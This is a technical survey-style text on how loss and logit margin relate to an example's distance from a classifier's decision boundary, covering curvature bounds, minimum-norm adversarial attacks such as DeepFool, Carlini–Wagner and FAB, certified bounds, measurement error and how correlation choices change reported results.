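A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. In a two-class model, the first-order estimate would be exact if the nearest point on the decision boundary were in the same region as the example. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested a version of this idea with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region into another. They drew lines from test images to adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

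These lines crossed many regions, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. Because neighbouring regions could still have similar gradients, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250%. This probably overstates the problem for estimating distance, because only the part of the gradient that points along the line affects how fast the margin falls there. Still, the error is far larger than the estimate's guarantee allows.

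The gap between one-step and many-step attacks gives more direct evidence. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) classified 38.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after FGSM but only 0.2% after a 20-step attack, both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM finds the best possible perturbation if the loss gradient is constant within the budget. So for at least 37.8% of the images, the gradient changed enough to make FGSM miss a perturbation that the longer attack found. Fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples brought the two accuracies much closer, to 61.0% and 56.9%.

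Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the budget. The average cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, it can stay the same when the slope changes. In the residual unit above, with the boundary at −0.5, the margin's gradient quadruples at zero but keeps its direction, so the cosine stays at 1.

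Local linearity can also disappear abruptly. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples, its accuracy dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% under a many-step attack around epoch 23, but jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Gradient alignment collapsed at the same time. They reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter could make the function highly nonlinear around an image, so the first-order estimate can fail badly even in a shallow network.

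### Bounds that include curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues bound the distance using the loss, its gradient and its curvature. They consider two classes, so the model misclassifies an example once its loss exceeds $\log 2$. Let $c = \log 2 - \ell(x)$ be the loss gap, the amount by which an attack must raise the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, assumed positive here, and $u$ the corresponding unit eigenvector, the direction in which the loss curves upward most. If the loss were exactly equal to its quadratic approximation at $x$, the $\ell_2$ distance would satisfy

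$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right) \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{|g \cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{(g \cdot u)^2}} - 1\right)$$

The lower bound comes from supposing that the loss has both its steepest slope and its greatest curvature in the direction of the perturbation. The upper bound comes from calculating the distance along $u$ at which the loss reaches $\log 2$. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the lower bound approaches $c/\|g\|$, which is the first-order estimate with the loss in place of the logit margin.

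Both bounds fall as curvature rises. Suppose an example has a loss of 0.093, so that the gap is 0.6, and its loss gradient has length 0.3 and points along $u$. The two bounds then coincide, giving a distance of 2 as the curvature approaches zero, 1.06 when it is 0.5, and 0.64 when it is 2. Two examples with the same loss and loss gradient can therefore differ threefold in distance.

When the gradient doesn't point along $u$, the bounds leave a gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $u$ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 in the normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

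They also trained networks with a penalty on curvature to test whether reducing it increases robustness. Under attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a normally trained ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy, and one trained with the penalty had 36.3%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. This is evidence that high curvature is a cause of short distances, although the penalty may also have changed the slopes and margins.

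### Why the loss gradient vanishes

The bounds have a practical weakness. They use the gradient of the loss, which shrinks towards zero as the loss does. With two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\|\nabla \ell\| = \left(1 - e^{-\ell}\right) s$$

The factor in front of the slope is the probability of the wrong class, which is approximately $\ell$ when the loss is small. At a loss of 0.0025, the loss gradient is about 1/400 of the local slope. With more than two classes, the loss gradient is at most the same factor times the largest slope among the rival classes.

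The loss gap $c$ never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, and does not compensate for the shrinking gradient, so the ratio $c/\|g\|$ grows without limit as an example becomes more confident. A two-class linear classifier with a slope of 1 shows how badly the ratio fails as an estimate of distance, because the true distance there equals the logit margin.

| True distance | Loss | Loss gap divided by loss gradient | Quadratic approximation |
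|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 4.75 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 37.5 | 7.78 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 279 | 22.7 |

The last column gives the value of both bounds, which coincide here. In the bottom row, the supposed lower bound is nearly four times the true distance. The algebra is correct, but it assumes a quadratic loss. The actual loss is almost flat far from the boundary and much steeper near it, so measurements at a confident example don't capture the rise. Dividing the logit margin by its slope gives the exact distance in every row.

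The classifier in this table is linear, so all of the curvature comes from converting logits into a loss. In a deep network, the logits can also curve as the input changes. The logit margin avoids the curvature from the conversion, so it is better than the loss for estimating the distance to the decision boundary when a training example's loss is close to zero. Curvature in the logits still affects this estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small loss gradients can give a false sense of robustness, because they hinder gradient-based attacks without necessarily moving the boundary farther away.

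### Networks with random weights

The relation between output and distance is much tighter in some networks that nobody has trained. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied very wide networks with random weights that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes by the sign of a single output $\phi(x)$. The absolute value of the output plays the role of the logit margin. They proved that, with high probability, the number of bit flips needed to change the class is approximately

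$$h^*(x) = \frac{|\phi(x)|}{2\sqrt{Q\,F'(1)}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ln n}}$$

where $Q$ is the variance of the output over random draws of the weights and $F'(1)$ describes how quickly the outputs for two similar strings become less correlated. Neither constant depends on the string, so distance is proportional to the absolute output.

The formula has a heuristic explanation. For any starting string, flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{Q F'(1)/n}$. An attacker can choose the most useful bits, which change the output by about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ times as much. This larger change is also about the same for every string, so every string has effectively the same slope, as in a linear classifier, and dividing $|\phi(x)|$ by it gives $h^*(x)$.

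In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, the average distance rose linearly with the absolute output, and the constant in the average distance was within 1.5% of the prediction. For ReLU networks, the average distance is at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi \ln n)}$. With 1,000 bits, this bound is 4.8 flips, while flipping bits at random takes roughly 330 flips to change the classification.

The result for continuous inputs is weaker. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021), by the same researchers, covers almost any combination of convolutional layers, fully connected layers, pooling and residual connections. It proves that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, an example's distance from the decision boundary is at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times its norm, where $n$ is now the number of input values. If typical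 input values stay the same size as $n$ grows, the guaranteed $\ell_1$ distance grows like $\sqrt{n}$, the $\ell_2$ distance stays constant, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Attacks on random residual networks matched this scaling.

This guarantee averages over all possible outputs, but its proof bounds the probability that a decision boundary passes within a radius $r$ for a given output $\phi_0$. The terms that weaken the bound grow at most in proportion to $r$, so for small radii, doubling $\phi_0$ doubles the radius guaranteed at a given probability. This radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, so unlike the formula for bit strings, it doesn't establish that distance is proportional to output.

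Several papers prove upper bounds with the same scaling. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers random networks whose layers become narrower, and *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one gradient step is enough in two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues extend this to networks of any fixed depth, as long as no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. They prove that the gradient barely changes in a large ball around the input, so the first-order estimate is accurate. Their proof allows slopes to differ more between examples, placing the slope between 1/8 and 8 for networks with two hidden layers.

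Depth alone therefore doesn't break the relation. Training can change it, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest. In the 2021 experiments, De Palma and colleagues trained residual networks on two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training cut the typical distance of CIFAR-10 images by roughly a factor of three but barely changed that of MNIST images. These experiments compared typical distances, so they don't show whether ranking individual images by output still ranked them by distance after training.

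### Can a confident example be arbitrarily unstable?

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* includes a theorem that seems to rule out any useful link between loss and robustness. For any three thresholds, there is a classifier and an example with a logit margin above the first, a loss below the second, and a local Lipschitz constant above the third. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which the logits change between any two points in a neighbourhood of the example. The paper concludes that an example can have a low loss or a large margin and still be in an unstable region.

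The proof constructs a two-class model with logits

$$f_1(z) = A - n\,(z - x_0)\cdot u, \qquad f_2(z) = 0$$

where $x_0$ is the example and $u$ is a unit vector. Making $A$ large gives $x_0$ a large margin and a small loss, and making $n$ large gives a large Lipschitz constant. But this model is linear everywhere, not just near $x_0$. Every example has the same slope, $n$, so ranking correctly classified examples by loss gives exactly the right order of distances.

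The theorem establishes that a given loss has no fixed meaning across models, because the weight norm can take any value. It doesn't establish that $x_0$ is easy to attack. The $\ell_2$ distance from $x_0$ to the boundary is $A/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, that distance is 0.01 if $A = 10$ and 1,000 if $A$ is a million, although the Lipschitz constant is the same in both cases.

A small change to the residual unit proves the stronger claim that the paper's argument requires. Let $g(x) = x - 999\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 1,000 for negative ones. At $x = -0.01$, the margin is 10, the loss is 0.000045 and the distance to the boundary is 0.01. At $x = 2$, the loss is 0.127 and the distance is 2. Within one model, the first point has far lower loss but is 200 times closer to the boundary, and a steeper negative side can make this contrast arbitrarily large.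 How often such contrasts occur in trained networks is an empirical question, since the construction shows only that they are possible.

### Why a Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee the order

A Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee that inputs with larger logit margins are farther from the decision boundary. It keeps the margin $m$ from falling faster than some rate $L$, so the distance is at least $m/L$ but can be larger. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the larger logit margin is also farther from the boundary. They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for a cutoff on the logit margin to separate robust from non-robust examples at any perturbation budget.

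Tightening the bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't correct the order. Dividing the original residual unit by 4 gives slopes of 1/4 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The margins at $x = 2$ and $x = -1$ become 0.5 and 1, while their distances to the decision boundary remain 2 and 1. The point with the larger margin is still closer to the boundary, and dividing by a larger number would lower the Lipschitz constant further without changing that.

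Comparing distances by margin also requires a limit on how shallow the slope can be. Suppose that every example has a straight path to the boundary along which the margin falls by at least $a$ per unit of distance. Then $d$ is between $m/L$ and $m/a$, so one example is certain to be farther from the boundary than another if its margin is more than $L/a$ times as large. In the residual unit, $L/a$ is 4. These bounds guarantee the order of every pair only when $L = a$.

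Ngnawé and colleagues propose a related condition under which margin consistency may hold. They treat the network as a feature extractor followed by a linear layer, and suggest that the extractor may preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. Input distances would then be proportional to feature-space distances, which are proportional to logit margins if the linear layer's weight differences have equal norms. The factor has to be the same for every example, but the residual unit scales distances by a different factor on each side of zero.

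In the networks they examined, input distance correlated with distance in feature space, which correlated with the logit margin. This is consistent with their hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations.

Ngnawé and colleagues also raise a concern about networks that are trained long after they classify every training example correctly. The features of each class can then converge towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all training examples in a class would have the same logits and the same loss, even if their distances differed. They note that it is never quite complete in practice, and that the small remaining differences may still carry information about distance. But smaller differences in margin make differences in slope matter more. If the spread of log margins fell from 0.8 to 0.2 while log slopes kept an independent spread of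 0.3, the correlation between log margin and log distance would drop from 0.94 to 0.55.

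## How is the smallest perturbation measured, and how large is the error?

For a deep network, a search estimates each example's distance and can miss the smallest perturbation. Some of the scatter between loss and distance may therefore come from search error rather than from the network.

### Why the exact distance is out of reach

A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space, so an algorithm could in principle find the nearest point on the decision boundary in every region and keep the closest. But there can be too many regions to search, because each ReLU is either on or off, and a network with only 72 of them has up to $2^{72}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, combinations. Croce and Hein note that finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in the worst case.

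Exact solvers rule out many combinations at once. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a solver called Reluplex, which determines whether any perturbation up to a given size produces a chosen class. Testing the midpoint of the possible range halves the range each time, so if the smallest perturbation's size is between 0 and 0.042, six tests locate it to within 0.001. Solvers at the time could handle a few hundred neurons. Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit of later exact methods at about 100,000 activations.

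For larger networks, researchers rely on attacks, which can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. So if several attacks succeed on an example, the smallest perturbation they find is the best estimate.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to where the decision boundary would then be, and repeats from the new point. Let $y$ be the original class and $x_k$ the point after $k$ steps. In the $\ell_2$ version, which *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes out, each iteration picks the rival class $j$ with the smallest ratio

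$$\frac{|f_j(x_k) - f_y(x_k)|}{\|w_j\|_2}, \qquad w_j = \nabla f_j(x_k) - \nabla f_y(x_k)$$

and then moves to

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{|f_j(x_k) - f_y(x_k)|}{\|w_j\|_2^2}\, w_j$$

DeepFool stops once the prediction changes. The ratio at the original image is the first-order estimate of distance, so the later steps correct for changes in slope. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier but is not guaranteed to do so for a neural network.

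DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary by stepping past it. In the residual unit with its boundary at −0.5, the first-order estimate of the distance from the example at $x = 2$ is 4, so DeepFool steps to −2. The prediction has changed there, so DeepFool stops and returns 4 instead of the true distance, 2.5.

DeepFool can also move farther from the original image than necessary, because each step goes to the point on the estimated boundary nearest to $x_k$, which may not be the point nearest to the original image. Croce and Hein point out that nothing in the algorithm steers it back toward the original image.

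### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) combines the size of the perturbation and its success in one objective. For a change to any wrong class, the $\ell_2$ version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

The second term is a penalty equal to $c$ times the remaining logit gap, and it becomes zero once another class's logit closes that gap. The original formula, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reproduces, is for making the model predict one chosen class. It also represents each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can vary $w$ freely without producing an invalid image.

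The constant $c$ has to be large enough for the attack to reach the boundary. If the margin $m$ falls at a constant slope $s$, the minimum is at a distance of $cs/2$ or $m/s$, whichever is smaller. With a margin of 2 and a slope of 1, the attack gets only halfway to the boundary when $c = 2$ and reaches it when $c$ is at least 4. The smallest sufficient value, $2m/s^2$, differs between examples, so the attack needs to search for $c$ as well as for the perturbation.

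The original objective also has a confidence parameter $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. It should be zero when measuring distance, because in the linear case a positive value adds $\kappa/s$ to the measured distance.

The penalty uses logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), this lets the attack succeed against defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest pixel change, so the $\ell_\infty$ version of the attack penalises the part of each pixel's change above a threshold. It lowers the threshold until it can no longer find a solution.

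In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, their attack needed a mean $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. Both attacks succeeded on every image. Each mean is an upper bound on the true mean smallest perturbation, so DeepFool's was at least 55% too high on MNIST and at least five times the true value on CIFAR-10.

### FAB

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's linearisation but pulls the search back towards the original image. Each iteration has four steps:

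1. Linearise the network at the current point and find the rival class whose estimated boundary is nearest.
2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, respecting the limits on pixel values exactly.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, or slightly beyond it.
4. If the prediction has changed, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original image.

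Suppose the original image is at (0, 0), the current point is (3, 1), and the estimated boundary is the line $x_1 = 4$. DeepFool would move to (4, 1), the current point's projection onto the line, which is 4.12 from the original. The original's projection is (4, 0), at a distance of 4. FAB moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on (4, 0) is the current point's distance to the line divided by the sum of both points' distances, here $1/(1+4)$, up to a fixed cap. Without the cap, FAB moves to (4, 0.8), at a distance of 4.08, and later iterations can remove more of the sideways movement.

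The step back also corrects overshooting. In the residual unit, FAB first lands at −2, as DeepFool does, but then moves back to −1.6. The slope there is 4, so the next linearisation correctly places the boundary at −0.5.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the straight line between the original image and its best adversarial image for a closer crossing of the decision boundary. It can also restart from random points at half the smallest distance found so far.

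Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's output, just as it doesn't change the true distance.

### Comparison with provably minimal distances

Carlini and colleagues measured the Carlini–Wagner attack's error directly in 2017. They trained two versions of a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, one of them with adversarial training. For each of 10 test images, they ran the attack towards all 9 wrong digits, then used Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation that produced that same wrong digit. This table covers the Reluplex searches that finished.

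| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Mean attack distance | Mean smallest distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal | $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because so few searches finished. The other averages are small, but in many individual cases the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, so the attack overestimated the distance by 43% to 67%. In the cases they examined, gradient descent had first moved away from the smallest perturbation and then settled in a worse local minimum.

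When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for other targets too. For one image of a 9, the provably minimal perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. An example's adversarial distance is the smallest perturbation size over all targets, and taking that minimum can't remove an error that the targets share.

These figures may not hold for examples far from the decision boundary. For the normally trained network in $\ell_\infty$, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in the searches that the solver finished but 0.063 over all 90, so the solver mostly finished on the closer cases. If low loss goes with a large distance, this comparison covers the examples with the lowest loss least.

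### Combining attacks

For networks too large for exact solvers, newer comparisons run many attacks and use the smallest perturbation any of them finds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks this way. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, and five contained programming errors. Many attacks also returned their last perturbation even if they had found a smaller successful one earlier. AttackBench avoids this by monitoring every query to the model and keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

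In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built on this method by running seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 1,000 images for each model and norm. They supplemented each attack's basic run with runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts. They then used a greedy algorithm to choose which runs to combine, with a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They made these choices using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

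Their score, the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), is 100% if a combination matches the best result in the whole pool on every image. Its definition uses areas under curves, but it can be rewritten in terms of distances:

$$1 - \text{AOI} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{attack}} - \bar d_{\text{best}}}{d_{\max} - \bar d_{\text{best}}}$$

The bars denote averages over correctly classified images, $d_{\max}$ is the largest of the pool's best distances, and any attack distance above $d_{\max}$ counts as $d_{\max}$. The mean scores on the 13 test models were:

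| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 passes | Ensemble, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

If the average distance is a quarter of the largest, a score of 99.6% means that the ensemble's distances are about 1.2% larger than the pool's best on average, and a score of 97.1% means that they are about 8.7% larger. Some of AutoAttack's shortfall may come from the comparison itself. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets and interpolate between the results.

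At the usual fixed budgets in $\ell_2$, the 12,000-pass ensemble lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet model it lowered robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. But in $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

Scionis and colleagues don't report scores for single attacks, so their results don't give a typical error for FAB or DeepFool alone. The scores are also relative to the pool of attacks, so the AOI doesn't reflect the error if every attack misses the same small perturbation. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, which may fail on models with uninformative gradients.

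### What certified lower bounds add

A certified lower bound is a proof that no perturbation up to some size $r$ changes the prediction. Together with a successful attack, it brackets the adversarial distance:

$$r \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; d_{\text{measured}}$$

If the brackets for two examples don't overlap, they show which example is farther from the decision boundary. For instance, a distance between 0.035 and 0.05 is certainly larger than one between 0.02 and 0.03. If the brackets are 0.02 to 0.04 and 0.03 to 0.05, the order is unknown. Attacks alone can never establish the order, because a better attack might always find a smaller perturbation for either example.

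Ngnawé and colleagues distinguish exact verifiers from faster methods that replace the network with a simpler approximation. The faster methods are conservative, so the radius they certify may be far below the true distance. They are also still hard to scale to wide residual networks and large transformers. Ranking examples by certified radius alone would still leave an error of unknown size, though it would be an underestimate instead of an overestimate.

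### Checking distances against AutoAttack

Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB, with no limit on perturbation size, to measure $\ell_\infty$ distances for all 10,000 test images in each dataset. To check these distances, they calculated the share of images that a model classified correctly and that had a measured distance above 8/255. They compared this share with the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, which estimates the same quantity.

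The mean absolute difference between the two was 1.3 across the CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 across the CIFAR-100 models. The paper gives no unit, but these are almost certainly percentage points, since it reports accuracies in percent. On 10,000 images, they correspond to net differences of 130 and 48 images.

This is good agreement, but the check tests the distances at only one threshold, 8/255 (about 0.031). If an image's true distance is 0.01 and FAB returns 0.03, the check misses the error because both values are below the threshold. The average could also hide a poor result on one model. Among 19 CIFAR-10 models, one difference of 15 points and eighteen of about 0.5 would average 1.3. The two measurements also aren't fully independent, since AutoAttack includes a version of FAB.

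### How measurement error changes the relation

If an attack overestimated every distance by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change. Only variation in the overestimate matters. Suppose this variation is unrelated to an example's margin or slope, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the overestimate. If margins and slopes are also independent, and the first-order estimate holds, the correlation between log margin and log measured distance is

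$$\frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Random measurement error thus weakens the correlation exactly as extra variation in slope would. With a spread of 0.8 in margins and 0.3 in slopes, the correlation is 0.94 without error, 0.91 if $\sigma_e = 0.2$, and 0.68 if $\sigma_e = 0.8$. Judging by the 2017 comparison, $\sigma_e$ is probably below 0.2 for a strong attack on a small network. DeepFool overestimates the smallest perturbation fivefold on average on CIFAR-10, so the spread of its errors could be much larger.

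Measurement error that depends on the loss can have the opposite effect. Loss gradients vanish as the loss approaches zero, so an attack that moves in proportion to the loss gradient starts slowly on low-loss examples. In a two-class linear classifier with a slope of 1, this attack, with a step size of 1, crosses the boundary in 4 steps from a margin of 1 but needs about 400 steps from a margin of 6. A limit of 100 steps would make the second example look impossible to attack, although it is only six times as far from the boundary.

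Suppose the attack succeeds but overestimates distance by a factor proportional to the square root of the margin. If margins and slopes both have a spread of 0.8, the correlation rises from its true value of 0.71 to 0.83. In a two-class linear classifier, distance is nearly linear in the logarithm of the loss when the loss is small. The error would bend that line, making measured distance rise more and more steeply as the loss falls. DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and FAB avoid this particular problem because they use differences between logits.

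Measurement error may also differ between models. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) ran DeepFool on two 50-layer residual networks with 1,000 ImageNet images. DeepFool took a median of 4 iterations on the normally trained network and 2 on the adversarially trained one, although the $\ell_2$ distance rose from 0.209 to 3.618. They attribute the faster convergence to the adversarially trained network's more linear behaviour. If errors are smaller on such networks, the correlation between training loss and robustness could look stronger there even if the underlying relation were the same. But Carlini and colleagues found little difference in error on their small networks. In the 35 $\ell_\infty$ searches that finished for both networks, the smallest perturbation improved on the attack's by an average of 12.3% with normal training and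 11.2% with adversarial training.

### What to record when an attack fails

A failed attack doesn't show that an example is robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) studied gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help find existing adversarial examples. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, one published defence kept 73.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard many-step attack, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed successful perturbations on at least 34.5% of the images.

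An attack with no size limit should always succeed on a correctly classified image, because it could turn every image into the same uniform grey. On that defence, PGD with no size limit still left 4% accuracy. Gomes takes such failures as a sign of gradient masking, and Cinà and colleagues note that failures at large size limits can also indicate a faulty implementation.

What to record depends on what the result establishes.

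| Result | What it establishes about the distance | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds at size $r$ | It is at most $r$ | The smallest such $r$, and the attack that found it |
| A fixed-budget attack fails at size $\varepsilon$ | Nothing | "No success up to $\varepsilon$", and the attack's settings |
| An unlimited attack fails | Nothing | A failure, and the number of steps and restarts |
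| A verifier rules out changes up to $r$ | It is at least $r$ | $r$, as a lower bound |

When an attack fails, recording $\varepsilon$ as the distance gives every failed example the same distance, which no one measured. Leaving failures out also distorts the results. In Carlini and Wagner's 2016 tests, the fast gradient sign method succeeded in only 42% of one set of MNIST attacks, and its mean perturbation of 0.26 covers only those successes. If failures are most common among low-loss examples, leaving them out removes much of the low-loss end of the relation between loss and distance. Recording failures separately keeps them available for statistical methods that can handle capped distances.

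If an attack fails to find an adversarial example, more steps, random restarts or a different attack may find one. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the Carlini–Wagner attack if necessary. A simple fallback that doesn't use gradients is to search the straight line between the image and another image in the dataset that the model assigns to a different class. This line must cross the decision boundary, and repeatedly halving the segment that contains a crossing gives a valid upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, though the bound may be far above the true value.

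## How do fitting choices change the apparent strength of the relation?

Researchers usually summarise the relation between the examples' losses and their measured distances with a single number. That number depends on several choices that have nothing to do with the network. Depending on the choice, an exact relation can look moderate or a loose one almost exact.

Five examples are enough to show the effect of fitting choices. Suppose a two-class linear model with $\|w\| = 1$ classifies all five correctly, and they lie at distances 1 to 5 from the decision boundary.

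| Distance | Loss | Natural log of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 0.127 | −2.06 |
| 3 | 0.049 | −3.02 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −4.01 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −5.00 |

The loss determines the distance exactly here, so anything short of a perfect correlation comes from the summary and not from the model.

### What each summary measures

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line:

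$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Across the five examples, the Pearson correlation between raw loss and distance is $-0.722/\sqrt{0.0642 \times 10} = -0.90$. Using the log of the loss instead changes it to −1.00.

Least squares fits the line with the smallest sum of squared errors in $y$. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* explains that $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $y$ that the line accounts for. For a straight line this is the square of Pearson's correlation, so the raw loss has an $R^2$ of 0.81. The other 19% is all due to curvature, though a reader could mistake it for scatter.

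Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), which compares per-example scores such as margins, defines it from the difference $D_i$ between an example's two ranks. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, is the share of example pairs that have the same order on both quantities minus the share that have opposite orders. Both rank correlations are −1 for the five examples, and the choice of loss scale doesn't affect them because taking a logarithm doesn't change the ranks.

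Kendall's version is easier to interpret. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a $\tau$ of 0.60, which means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree. Ngnawé and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 0.74 between logit margin and distance in several networks, which means that 87% of pairs agree. But $\tau$ is usually smaller than the other coefficients on the same data. In the earlier bell-curve case, where the Pearson correlation was 0.71 and $\tau$ was 0.50, Spearman's correlation would be 0.69, so two groups could report 0.69 and 0.50 for identical scatter.

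### Adding one outlier

A sixth example might have a loss of 0.0025 and a distance of only 0.5. No two-class linear model could produce these values along with those of the other five, but a deep network could if its margin fell steeply around that example.

| Summary | Five examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, raw loss | −0.90 | −0.49 |
| Pearson, log loss | −1.00 | −0.22 |
| Spearman | −1 | −0.14 |
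| Kendall | −1 | −0.33 |

The new example has the lowest loss and the shortest distance, so its two ranks are equal. The other five examples have rank differences of 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, whose squares add up to 40, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 240/210 = -0.14$. Of the fifteen pairs, loss and distance still give opposite orders for the ten without the new example, but the same order for the five with it, so the Kendall correlation is $(5-10)/15 = -0.33$.

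The Pearson correlation is $-0.513/\sqrt{0.0726 \times 15.2} \approx -0.49$ for the raw loss and $-3.51/\sqrt{16.5 \times 15.2} \approx -0.22$ for the log loss. The log scale made the relation straight but gives the weaker correlation, because it puts the outlier farther from the average than any other example. The raw scale squeezes all low-loss examples together. The outlier's raw loss is 0.084 below the average, hardly farther than the 0.079 of the example at distance 5, and the example at distance 1 dominates the calculation. In the numerator, the outlier contributes +0.17 against −0.69 from the others, which cancels a quarter of their total. On the log scale it contributes +5.10 against −8.61, which cancels 59%.

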